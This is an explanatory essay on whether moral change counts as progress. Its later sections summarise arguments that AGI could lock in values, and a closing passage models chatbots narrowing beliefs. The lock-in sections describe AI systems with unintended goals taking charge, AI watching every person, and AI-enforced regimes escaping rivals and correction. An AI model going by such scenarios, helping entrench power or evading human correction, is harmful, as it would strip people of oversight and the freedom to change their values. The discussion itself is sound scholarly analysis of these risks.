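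According to MacAskill, Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, who at the peak made up a quarter of its workforce. An industrial, highly educated country could therefore bring back forced labour on a huge scale more than a century after the British abolition campaign began. It is much harder to say how long the practice would have lasted after a German victory. The Soviet Union, an imperfect comparison, held as many as six million people in forced labour in 1946, after winning the war, but had largely given up the system by the end of the 1950s. But it was competing with free-labour countries for influence, a pressure that a Germany in control of Europe might not have faced.

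Smaller changes to history are easier to judge because they require fewer guesses beyond the known facts. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at age six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one.

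## Whether the direction of change is improvement

If the campaign against slavery had failed, most free people today would probably have grown up accepting slavery, as most free people did in 1700. People judge the past by values they inherited from it, so history tends to look like movement towards their own values. Because of this selection problem, a growing resemblance to present values is poor evidence of improvement, since people would find one whichever way values had moved. It doesn't follow that abolition was no improvement.

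### A random walk that looks like progress

Suppose a society's view on some moral question is a point on a line, and in each generation a coin toss moves it one unit to the left or right. After 100 tosses, the people then alive measure how far each earlier generation's view was from their own.

After *t* tosses, 100 − *t* remain. Each remaining step is +1 or −1, so its square is 1, and because the tosses are independent, the products of different steps average out to zero. This gives a simple formula:

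expected squared distance from the endpoint = 100 − *t*

The expected squared distance from the society's final position is 100 at the start, 50 halfway and 0 at the end, although nothing steered the society towards that position. On a single question, the society may move past its final position and come back. Over 50 unrelated questions, most of these fluctuations average out, so almost any such history will look like a fairly steady approach to the present.

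The same change would look like a long decline to someone who still held the original values, because the expected squared distance from those values grows from 0 to 50 to 100.

Even if moral change isn't random, it may not be improvement. If growing wealth or a conquering army had pushed values steadily in one direction, the people at the end would still approve of the values they held. Evidence against a random walk is evidence that something caused the trend, but the cause might have nothing to do with whether the new values are better.

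### Huemer's argument for moral truth

The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that the right explanation of the trend would also show that it is an improvement. The argument of Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Over centuries, societies around the world have moved towards liberal values on many issues.
2. The best explanation is that people are slowly coming to recognise moral truths, and that liberal values are close to those truths.
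3. Until someone finds a better explanation, it is therefore reasonable to think that liberal values are roughly correct.

He uses "liberal values" to mean treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion. His evidence includes the end of legal slavery, the abolition of torture in most countries, votes for women and the collapse of the European empires. He also counts no real democracies in 1800, but about half of all countries are democracies today.

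Huemer gives three reasons why these changes in values can't be a random walk. They have gone in the same direction for centuries, they have reached nearly every society, and they fit together. Opposition to slavery, to torture and to conquest all follow from respect for individuals. A society that instead came to believe that pleasure is good, that fetuses have rights and that people may break promises would have adopted three unrelated opinions.

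He struggles to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Strimling and colleagues did find falling support for equal rights for immigrants and rising acceptance of beating children, but these trends cover only a few decades. Factory farming is a more serious omission from his list. Anyone who lists the great moral changes of history is likely to start with issues on which the present looks good.

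To defend the second premise, Huemer has to reject the rival explanations. He thinks no explanation based on biological evolution works. If liberal values had always helped people to have more surviving children, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they never did, evolution can't explain why people hold them now. If they began to help only recently, liberals should have been having more children than their opponents. Genes also change far too slowly to explain shifts as rapid as the abolition of segregation laws in the United States in the 1960s.

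His own explanation relies on reformers. People start out with badly mistaken moral beliefs because their feelings and their culture mislead them, but some are a little less biased than others. Small departures from one's culture are easier than large ones, so these less biased people see only the next error. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century that governments should tolerate other religions, but he did not extend this to atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents, and more of them are writers, teachers or leaders. Once they have moved society a little, later reformers can see the next error.

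Huemer argues that a moral truth, such as the wrongness of slavery, can help explain social change even though it can't physically affect anyone's brain, because an explanation need not name a cause. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery is unjust, and people tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust, then abolition was likely. He adds that mathematical truths don't physically affect brains either, yet people know some of them.

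Huemer also discusses a form of the selection problem. He accepts that most of us would have thought slavery acceptable if we had been born in the American South two hundred years ago. He replies that people know the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old even though they learned this from their culture and would have learned something false in another one. This still counts as knowledge because their culture used a reliable method to find out.

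The comparison is helpful but limited. Geologists can explain their method to someone who rejects the result, and that person can check it, but we have no similar way to identify the less biased people of the past. Locke looks less biased because later generations came to agree with him. In the early twentieth century, many educated and influential reformers supported the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit. They fit Huemer's description of a reformer in every respect except that most people now think they were wrong.

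### Explanations that leave out moral truth

Philosophers call an explanation of a belief "debunking" if it would work equally well whether or not the belief were true. In 2020, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster offered a debunking explanation of the liberal trend that combines several causes. He accepts that there has been a broad trend but thinks it is less solid than Huemer suggests.

His first point is that the changes were not independent. Slavery was often a racist practice, so campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped, and campaigners for women's rights borrowed the language of other movements. Countries also influenced one another. They negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together through the United Nations, after a war in which they had seen where racism and dictatorship could lead. This is Galton's problem again, applied to issues as well as countries,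 and it greatly reduces the coincidence that Huemer wants to explain.

The remaining causes include trade, schooling, health and industry, which changed in many countries around the same time. Hopster thinks moral norms often help people solve problems of living together, so societies with similar problems will tend to adopt similar norms. For instance, when people of different ethnic groups have to deal with one another regularly, a norm of equal treatment is useful to all of them.

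Hopster also explains how reasoning can change norms without detecting moral truths. People dislike being caught in a contradiction. If a dog owner who condemns dog fighting can't say why factory farming is different, she may change her mind about one of them, though the demand for consistency doesn't determine which. Hopster acknowledges that people have also resolved such conflicts by caring about fewer beings, and he uses history and circumstances to explain why they often cared about more instead.

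The timing of abolition favours Hopster's account. People had condemned slavery for centuries before a mass movement formed, so the moral insight came long before the change. Hopster cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded once wage labour offered a workable alternative. Hanno Sauer makes a similar objection to Huemer in *Moral Teleology* (2023). Humans have long been able to reason, and influential people have long argued against prejudice, so reasoning alone can't explain why the liberal changes came so late. Huemer could reply that reasoning needed wealth and literacy to be effective, but then he relies on the same social causes as Hopster, and the moral truths add little to the explanation.

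Another debunking explanation is that people want peace, trade and secure property out of self-interest, and the societies that result make it easier to feel for strangers. Some philosophers reply that this supports a kind of moral realism. If moral truths are truths about what it would be rational for people to do given their own goals, then people who learn to pursue their interests more wisely are learning moral truths. But this would not support Huemer's realism, in which moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants.

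Wealth is the simplest rival explanation. Huemer considers the idea that security makes people liberal, but objects that aristocrats were rich and secure yet oppressed everyone else. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives a reason to doubt this objection. Differences between rich and poor societies often don't match differences between rich and poor people within a society. For example, richer societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine, but richer people within a society spend a smaller share. So liberal values could spread as a society grows rich even if its richest members were never especially liberal. The post concludes that wealth fits the evidence better than the gradual learning of moral truths.

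The same post questions whether opinions have converged at all, since it isn't obvious that they vary less than they did thousands of years ago. Jackson and Medvedev found divergence over the past forty years, which supports this doubt for that period. Huemer could reply that societies may all be moving towards the same place at different speeds, but on some questions they moved in opposite directions.

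Even real convergence would not be enough to establish moral truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies to an earlier argument by the philosopher Smith, who also took growing agreement as a sign of moral truth. It mainly objects that people can come to agree through causes other than reasoning, so a realist must also show that they agreed for the right reasons. A realist would need to rule out cases like the Mormons' change of mind about polygamy.

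None of this shows that liberal values are mistaken. If Hopster is right, their spread is just not evidence that they are good. He thinks that people who reject moral realism can still speak of moral progress.

### Sauer's progress without moral facts

Sauer agrees that moral truths aren't needed to explain the trend, but still thinks the trend is an improvement. Wheels have improved since prehistory without becoming truer, and norms can similarly improve by getting better at helping people cooperate and live well.

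He explains this as a form of selection. Each generation copies its elders' moral code with small changes. Some changes are random, but others happen because people are more willing to adopt norms that serve their interests. People also imitate groups that seem to be doing well, and try to move to them. Laws and other institutions then preserve the gains so that later generations don't have to rediscover them.

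He thinks several kinds of improvement follow. As a group grows, its members need to cooperate with more strangers, which encourages them to treat outsiders fairly. Larger groups also contain more ways of life. When people see others thrive without following a rule, they may stop seeing it as a moral one, which is how de-moralization spreads.

Sauer calls this a teleology without goals, meaning that moral change tends towards improvement but has no final destination. He allows for setbacks and for societies that get stuck, and suggests that progress may come in bursts followed by long slow periods. These allowances make the theory believable but hard to test, because a decade of decline doesn't count against it and he doesn't say how long a decline would have to last to do so.

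The theory also needs a standard of improvement. Sauer counts a change as progress if, for example, more people are better off, harmful or unnecessary norms disappear, the moral circle expands appropriately, or people have more say in how they are governed. These criteria look much like the values of an educated European in 2023, so he considers whether the argument is circular.

His first reply is that people also judge past science by present science, and nobody thinks this makes scientific progress an illusion. But scientists can also point to successes that people with older theories would have had to admit, such as predicting an eclipse to the minute. Someone defending moral progress needs similar evidence that people with older moral views would have had to accept.

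His second reply is that present values grew out of older ones as people found that the old rules worked badly and tried others, so the change was not an arbitrary switch from an unrelated system. He compares this to chess players who gradually adopt some poker rules because many of them are unhappy with chess. This is a better reply, but it depends entirely on the reasons for each change. In the random walk, every position also grows out of the one before it. Continuity with the past distinguishes learning from wandering only if people changed their rules because the old ones had failed by standards they already held.

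Some parts of Sauer's standard pass this test. Parents in 1500 did not want their children to die, so a fall in child deaths is an improvement by their standards as well as ours. The same is true of less hunger and pain. Sauer also argues that people in all cultures and periods agree on more basic values than philosophers usually assume. If he is right, people in other periods shared many of our present standards.

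Other parts of Sauer's account depend on the values of the person judging, such as whether a norm is "unnecessary" or the moral circle has expanded "appropriately". A villager in 1500 might have considered a decline in prayer a disaster, even if her descendants were well fed. Sauer therefore has a good answer to the selection problem for health and material welfare, but not for much of the change in norms about sex, family and religion that surveys record.

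One of Sauer's own examples also raises a problem for his expectation that norms with no tangible benefit will fade away. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon process manioc, a root that contains cyanide, by scraping, grating and washing it and leaving part of it to stand for two days before baking. The poison takes years to cause visible harm, so cooks follow the steps without knowing why they matter. Sauer uses this to show that a culture can store more knowledge than any of its members has. But a cook who skipped a step would save work and notice nothing wrong for years, so the step would seem to her to have no tangible benefit.

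### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks modern societies may be making this mistake on a huge scale. He argues that for most of history, selection between cultures kept norms roughly suited to survival. The world contained thousands of small cultures, and their norms changed slowly. Cultures with harmful norms tended to shrink, starve or lose wars, and others replaced them.

Hanson thinks all of this has weakened in the past few centuries. Peasant cultures merged into nations, and the educated classes of different nations increasingly share one outlook. Peace, wealth and medicine keep a culture going even if its norms are bad for it. Activists and rapid economic change alter norms faster than before. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, and he expects it to do harm because few of the possible changes to a working set of norms would improve it.

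Hanson worries about what happens when cultures merge. Among a hundred separate villages, bad norms can ruin a few while the others carry on, but if all the villages merge into one culture, there is no other culture left to replace it if its norms go bad. He expects business methods to keep improving, because businesses still compete and often fail, while the norms that a whole society shares get worse.

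Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its size without immigration, and many rich countries are well below that. At 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, so after three generations the size falls to about 30 percent of the original. Hanson blames norms that favour long education, demanding careers and intensive parenting. He expects insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish, to eventually replace the mainstream.

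How quickly this could happen depends on how many children stay in the group. Suppose such a group makes up 1 percent of a population and has 4.2 children per woman, while everyone else has 1.4. If all its children stay, it will make up about 45 percent of the population after four generations and 71 percent after five. If half the children in each generation leave and adopt the majority's habits, it will make up only about 6 percent after five.

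Falling fertility is strong evidence that norms can spread without helping their followers survive, as the Brazilian soap operas showed on a small scale. It is weaker evidence that norms drift randomly, because random changes should have raised fertility in some rich countries and lowered it in others, but it has fallen in nearly all of them. *Testing Moral Progress* lists low fertility among the differences between rich and poor societies, which suggests that wealth pushes norms in a particular direction. Hanson can accept this, because his conclusion requires only that survival no longer controls the direction of change.

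The assumption that cultures are merging is also questionable. The countries Jackson and Medvedev studied diverged most on sex, family and death, the subjects most closely tied to having children. But fertility has fallen in countries on both sides of these disagreements, so the remaining variety may not be the kind that matters to Hanson.

The deepest disagreement is between Hanson and Sauer. Both think selection shapes norms, but Sauer means selection by attraction, in which people copy or move to societies where life looks better, while Hanson means selection by survival. A country with few births can still attract migrants and imitators, and Sauer argues that low birth rates don't stop a society from growing. But if the migrants' home countries adopt the same norms and have fewer children too, attraction can't keep every population from shrinking.

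Judging values by whether they survive at least doesn't favour present values, but survival is not a moral standard. Slave societies lasted for thousands of years. If Hanson is right, liberal norms may not last and the movement towards them may not continue, but that wouldn't make them wrong, any more than a kind person is wrong for having no children. Norms would do serious harm, though, if they left a society with too few people to care for its elderly.

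### Tests that do not start from present values

A fairer test of improvement would use a standard that people on both sides of a change could accept. The simplest such standard is whether the change corrected a factual error. Locke refused to tolerate atheists because he thought that promises and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist", which is a claim about how people behave. If atheists turn out to keep their promises about as often as believers do, Locke would have had to admit that his reason fails.

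This test can show that people were right to reject a particular argument for an old norm, but not that the new norm is right, because there may have been other arguments for the old one. People may also have offered the factual claim as an excuse for a norm they wanted to keep anyway. One way to find out is to see whether those who accept the correction also give up the norm. Some disagreements, such as the one about the wishes of the dead, don't depend on facts at all.

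The second candidate is greater consistency. Most people in any period think that like cases should be treated alike, so a change that removes an exception nobody can justify is an improvement by the standards of both the earlier and the later generation. Sauer points out that people who give their own group moral standing because its members can reason or suffer will find that outsiders can too. They then have to include the outsiders or find another reason to exclude them.

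Testing for consistency is a good way to expose special pleading, but a society can become consistent by becoming worse. The dog owner could remove the inconsistency by no longer objecting to dog fighting, and a ruler could remove one by treating everyone with equal cruelty. The test therefore works best together with judgements that neither side wants to give up, such as that hurting someone for no reason is wrong.

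The third candidate is to ask people who have lived under both norms which they prefer. This comes closest to a direct comparison, but people tend to get used to whatever surrounds them, so they may prefer the new norm only because they live under it now. People who move between societies are also unlikely to be typical of those they left behind.

Comparing people who moved in opposite directions can partly separate a norm's appeal from the effect of habit. Suppose that 70 percent of people who move from society A to society B prefer B's norm, and 70 percent of those who move from B to A prefer A's. We would expect this if people simply get used to their surroundings. If instead 85 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second prefer B's norm, that norm has an advantage that habit doesn't explain. The two groups could still differ in their reasons for moving, so researchers would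 need to ask about those reasons.

No such survey exists for slavery, but people's actions indicate what they preferred. Enslaved people often risked their lives to escape, while very few free people tried to become slaves. After emancipation, freed people resisted conditions that resembled slavery. Many former owners, who had also lived under both systems, wanted slavery back. The test gives a clear answer if each person's preference counts equally, since enslaved people far outnumbered their owners in the sugar colonies. But a slaveholder would have rejected counting preferences equally, so even this test relies on some belief in equality.

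This argument makes fewer assumptions than Huemer's because it doesn't assume that liberal values as a whole are correct. A slaveholder who says the enslaved don't count has to explain why, and his explanation would have to be factually correct and consistent. Defenders of slavery often said that Africans were incapable of governing themselves, which the Haitians disproved by founding a state.

Cohabitation is harder to judge this way. The best witnesses would be people who had lived under both norms, and they might well disagree. A couple who could not afford a wedding had reason to welcome the change, but a woman whose partner left her with a child might have been safer under the old rule. Most people who knew both norms in Stockholm died long before anyone thought to survey them. Researchers could still interview people who move today between countries that accept cohabitation and countries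 that condemn it, provided they include people moving in both directions.

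## What value lock-in is and how advanced AI could cause it

People can compare two norms from experience only while both are practiced somewhere. Value lock-in could leave later generations with little chance to try values other than the dominant ones.

The fullest argument that value lock-in could happen is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

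### What counts as lock-in

According to Finnveden and colleagues, value lock-in occurs when an event narrows the range of values that powerful actors might end up with. After the event, all of them hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

Suppose that ten moral outlooks each have a 10 percent chance of guiding the world's most powerful governments a million years from now. A war that raised one outlook's chance to 95 percent would be a lock-in event. If the war raised it only to 15 percent, the effect would be lasting but the outcome would still be uncertain. These are the probabilities that an observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so people living through a lock-in event might not realise it.

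Several other things look like lock-in:

- **Persistence** means only that a norm lasts. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but later generations still had a chance to end it, and they did.
- **Stagnation** means that a society stops changing in general. A society with locked-in values could go on inventing things and growing richer.
- **Entrenchment** is an effort to make power or ideas harder to remove. It often fails, and lock-in could also happen without anyone intending it.
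- **Voluntary agreement** is harder to separate from lock-in. If people debated freely for a thousand years and reached a view they were very unlikely to abandon, the definition would count this as lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues consider it a drawback that their definition doesn't distinguish such a society from one that made a rash decision.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as a state in which key features of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. This definition excludes cases where a ruler could change the law but never will.

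William MacAskill thinks such rulers are a central case. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he calls Finnveden and colleagues' definition the best he knows but finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a trap that nobody can leave. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and other large, lasting influences. For example, the United States or China might become the world's dominant power and then change its system of government many times, but which of them had won could still affect the far future. MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily have been different, last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be.

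### A queen's attempt to restore Catholicism

Queen Mary I of England tried to make her country Catholic again in the 1550s. She ordered everyone to attend Mass and burned Protestants at the stake. She died childless in 1558, and her Protestant half-sister Elizabeth took the throne. Elizabeth soon outlawed the Mass and penalised people who stayed away from Anglican services.

Although Mary could frighten her subjects, she couldn't choose her successor's beliefs. Finnveden and colleagues list the ageing and death of leaders as one of four common reasons why past regimes failed to last. The others are foreign intervention, rebellion, and new technologies that favour or spread different values. The printing press, for instance, had helped spread Protestantism before Mary came to power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could weaken all four.

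### Storing values without loss

Their argument begins with how to preserve a detailed record of someone's values. Writing does this poorly. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, recorded too little of their thinking for us to know what they would say about a dilemma created by a new technology. An AGI could spend years discussing difficult cases with its makers and then answer questions on their behalf long after their deaths. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, people could consult the copy directly.

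Digital copies can also correct one another. Suppose that a computer stores three copies of a file, and that each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of getting a particular digit wrong. If the computer goes with the majority, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03 percent.

With five copies, the error rate falls to about 0.001 percent.

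The same method works over very long periods. If each stored bit (a 0 or a 1) had a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, a single bit would have only a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. But if the computer kept five copies of each bit and corrected them by majority vote every day, a petabyte of data, or 8 quadrillion bits, would have about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving that long without an error. Someone would still have to supply electricity and replace old machines.

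These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is reasonable for small hardware faults. But a meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest keeping copies all over the world and replacing any that are lost.

### AI systems that keep to their values

Even a perfect record of someone's values wouldn't lock them in unless AI systems acted on it. Researchers don't yet know how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because the AI need not be smarter than people, its values need not match its makers' exactly, and a regime without rivals could run slow, expensive safety checks. If nobody solves the problem, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end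 up in charge, and humans would probably still not be free to keep changing their values.

The next difficulty is that an AI's values could drift as it learns, even if its memory is fully intact. People sometimes change their values when they hear a new argument, and AI systems might too.

Finnveden and colleagues would therefore keep the original AI unchanged and start a fresh copy whenever a difficult question came up. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

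The fresh copy would still have to learn about the case, which could change its judgement. The institution could start several copies, give each of them the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. If the order changed the answers, that would be a warning sign. Copies that had learned little could also check the decisions of those that had learned a lot.

Majority voting helps here too, but only against errors that the systems don't all share. If three AI systems each misjudge 1 percent of cases for unrelated reasons, their majority will misjudge about 0.03 percent, just as with the files. But copies of one AI are likely to share its flaws. If a tenth of each system's errors, or 0.1 percent of cases, come from a flaw that all three have, the majority will be wrong in about 0.12 percent of cases, four times as many as before. Adding more copies can't bring the rate below 0.1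 percent. If all the errors are shared, the rate stays at 1 percent.

A misleading argument that exploits a common flaw could therefore persuade every copy at once. As a last resort, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could keep its AI systems away from troublesome arguments, or even halt philosophy and technological progress. But to block an argument, the institution would have to notice that it was dangerous, and if every copy found it convincing, none might report it. A complete halt would be safer for the institution's values, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them.

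### Disasters and rivals

An institution that kept its values could still be destroyed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years and almost no chance of surviving for ten million.

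AI systems could be much hardier than people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because they can fill the sky with dust and stop crops from growing. AI systems running on nuclear power wouldn't need crops, and they couldn't catch human diseases.

The argument rules out human rivals by assuming an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, people could no longer weaken the institution by going on strike or, as soldiers, by refusing to defend it. This would remove much of the pressure from below that Elizabeth Anderson thinks makes the powerful listen.

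In principle, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain. That comes to about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the cost below $900 a year.

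They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It might be enough to control the most destructive weapons and stop anyone from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. They are most uncertain about cyberattacks, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with centralised power.

### Immortality, designed successors and space settlement

MacAskill describes several other developments that could preserve values, some of which don't require a single dominant power. The table shows which cause of past moral change each development would weaken. The last column contains inferences from his account.

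| Development | Cause of moral change it weakens | What could still change values |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Replacement of older generations by younger ones | Persuasion and new experiences |
| Designed successors | Imperfect transmission from one generation to the next | Design mistakes, or designers who want open-minded successors |
| Control over one's own beliefs | Persuasion | Beliefs that people chose not to fix |
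| Technological maturity, when no major inventions remain | New technologies that favour different values | Arguments and social movements |
| Concentration of power | Competition and criticism from rivals | A ruler who changes their mind |
| Space settlement | Conquest, if settled star systems are easy to defend | Changes within each settlement |

MacAskill illustrates immortality by imagining that Stalin had been able to copy his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Evidence from real dictatorships is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, apparently because most dictators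 lose power for other reasons.

Immortality might have a larger effect on public opinion, because Kiley and Vaisey found that few adults make lasting changes to their views. In the earlier example of 1,000 adults, support for a practice rose from 500 to 654 in a decade, mostly because young people replaced old ones. If nobody had died or come of age, persuading one in ten of the 500 opponents would have raised support to only 550.

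Designing our successors' values could have an even stronger effect. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences people choose, and thinks parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on subjects designed to approve of him. Lock-in could also happen in a democracy if each generation made sure the next shared its morals. For example, if Swedish priests in 1850 had been able to choose the next generation's values, Swedes might still consider it scandalous for unmarried couples to live together.

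Space settlement could preserve the balance of power between groups. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after AGI, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. But a group that keeps its territory can still change its values, so space settlement would lock in values only in combination with something else, such as immortality or designed successors.

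### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for 10 years. They use that time to find ways to stay in power for another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 20 periods last 10 × (2²⁰ − 1) years, or about 10 million years. If the regime has a 5 percent chance of losing power in each period, its chance of surviving all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The result depends heavily on the failure rate. The chance of survival would be about 82 percent at a failure rate of 1 percent per period, but only about 1 percent at a rate of 20 percent.

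A constant 5 percent risk per period also requires the yearly risk to fall steeply, from about 0.5 percent in the first period to about 1 in 100 million in the twentieth, which lasts more than five million years. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.5 percent, the regime would have about a 47 percent chance of lasting 150 years and only about a 0.17 percent chance of lasting 1,270 years.

A regime that kept its risk of falling at 5 percent per period would still fall eventually. It would have about a 15 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, and that chance would keep shrinking over longer spans. To have a real prospect of lasting forever, it would need to keep reducing the risk from one period to the next. If the risk started at 5 percent and halved each period, the regime would have about a 90 percent chance of never falling.

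Escape velocity requires each success to make the next one easier, and the history of human institutions gives little reason to expect this. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson cites research suggesting that a company's risk of dying does not depend on its age, and that ancient states became more fragile as they got older.

Finnveden and colleagues would answer that past states failed for reasons that AGI could remove. That makes history a weaker guide, but it doesn't establish how low the risk of failure would be with AGI. A 5 percent risk over the first decade or two is believable, because many governments have lasted that long. Nobody has such evidence for a period of five million years, so the estimates for later stages depend entirely on arguments about technology that doesn't exist yet.

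MacAskill suggests that even the American founders might turn out to have locked in some of their values. The Constitution has helped preserve liberal ideas for more than two centuries. If the United States leads the development of advanced AI and builds liberal ideas into AI-enforced institutions, those ideas could last far longer.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubts that immortality would stabilise values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's earlier book, he points out that companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but programmers keep changing it.

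Hanson also worries, in *Will World Government Rot?*, that a world government would "rot" as large software systems do. He explains that programmers adapt these systems to new hardware and new customers, and each change tends to make the parts depend more on one another. Further changes become more expensive, until the owners throw the system away and start again. Legal systems have a similar problem. The Roman emperor Justinian had to have Rome's laws reorganised and simplified.

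These examples combine two different problems. Organisations change their values partly because new people join them, and an AI institution could avoid this by relying on fresh copies of its original AI. But it could still become too complicated or rigid to respond to new conditions, and collapse even though its values had not changed.

An institution that stopped change everywhere would have less need to adapt, but it could do this only if it already controlled the world. Until it did, it would have to keep up with its rivals without letting its values drift. This is a serious difficulty for the argument that lock-in is feasible, which mostly assumes an institution that already has that control.

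Hanson also doubts that any single power would win. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios might produce a takeover, the one in which an AI suddenly improves itself and leaves everyone else behind, and he considers it unlikely. Many immortal beings could go on competing instead.

MacAskill gives a partial answer in his newer essay. He argues that even a small lead could become decisive if AI greatly accelerated its own development. He also describes how lock-in could happen with several powers still in place. For example, two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI systems to enforce it.

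Competition alone could also narrow the range of values. Hanson accepts that, in a stable universe, the values that compete best might eventually become the most common. But he thinks values would converge much faster if a central authority restricted competition. MacAskill proposes a long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity would debate its values before taking irreversible steps. Hanson sees a risk in this because an authority strong enough to protect the debate could also fix its outcome.

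In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admits that he overlooked a danger because he expected any world government to be too incompetent to last. Under futarchy, a system he proposed, people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. This might make a world government work much better. If the government's goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents happy, it might hold off every rival while its culture drifted towards extinction. Its power would then be locked in even though many of its people's values were still changing.

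### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible but say much less about how likely it is. They consider the arguments about storage, disasters and rivals solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep their values. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and are more confident that the chance is at least 20 percent.

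Finnveden and colleagues also accept that almost nobody might want an institution they couldn't later change. But people might want permanent protection against terrible weapons or an ideology they fear. AGI could also make society change so fast that leaders would need unusual stability just to survive and keep their positions for a normal lifetime. Finnveden and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting different groups to agree, rather than the cost.

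Lock-in becomes more likely over time if societies can enter a stable state but can't easily leave it. If the chance of entering one stayed at 0.1 percent per year, there would be a 63 percent chance of it happening within a thousand years. This reasoning assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall to zero. People could try to permanently rule out the lock-in of bad values, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that this may itself require some stability.

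MacAskill expects that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement and depends partly on when AGI arrives.

In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus of a 77 percent chance that AGI, by one definition, will arrive by 2045 and a 90 percent chance that it will arrive by 2100.

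Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in might not become possible as soon as AGI exists, because it could take longer to develop AI that is stable enough. But MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come before the technology does, if an already powerful group can keep its power until the technology arrives.

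## Whether today's language models narrow the range of values

Some researchers think conversations with chatbots are already making people's values more alike, though no existing AI system could keep values fixed for a million years. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. Chatbots run on language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. A model learns from text people have written, then from people's ratings of which of two answers they prefer. It repeats the common views to its users, who adopt some of them. Developers then train the next model on new text and ratings from those users. A view that starts out slightly more common than the alternatives could become more so with each new model.

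Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of this idea in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. This could happen without AGI or a world government.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements with random errors. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it learned its answer partly from them. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI learns from the resulting estimates.

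Whether this does lasting harm depends on trust. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The group ends up at the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and at a false answer if the product is larger than 1.

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.08. One unit of evidence that passes from the people to the AI and back returns as 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 units, spread across the group. It returns as 0.41 units the next time, and keeps shrinking. If both weights are 0.12, it returns as 1.44 units, then 2.07, and keeps growing. The earliest measurements then far outweigh all later ones, and the group becomes confident in whatever errors those early measurements contained.

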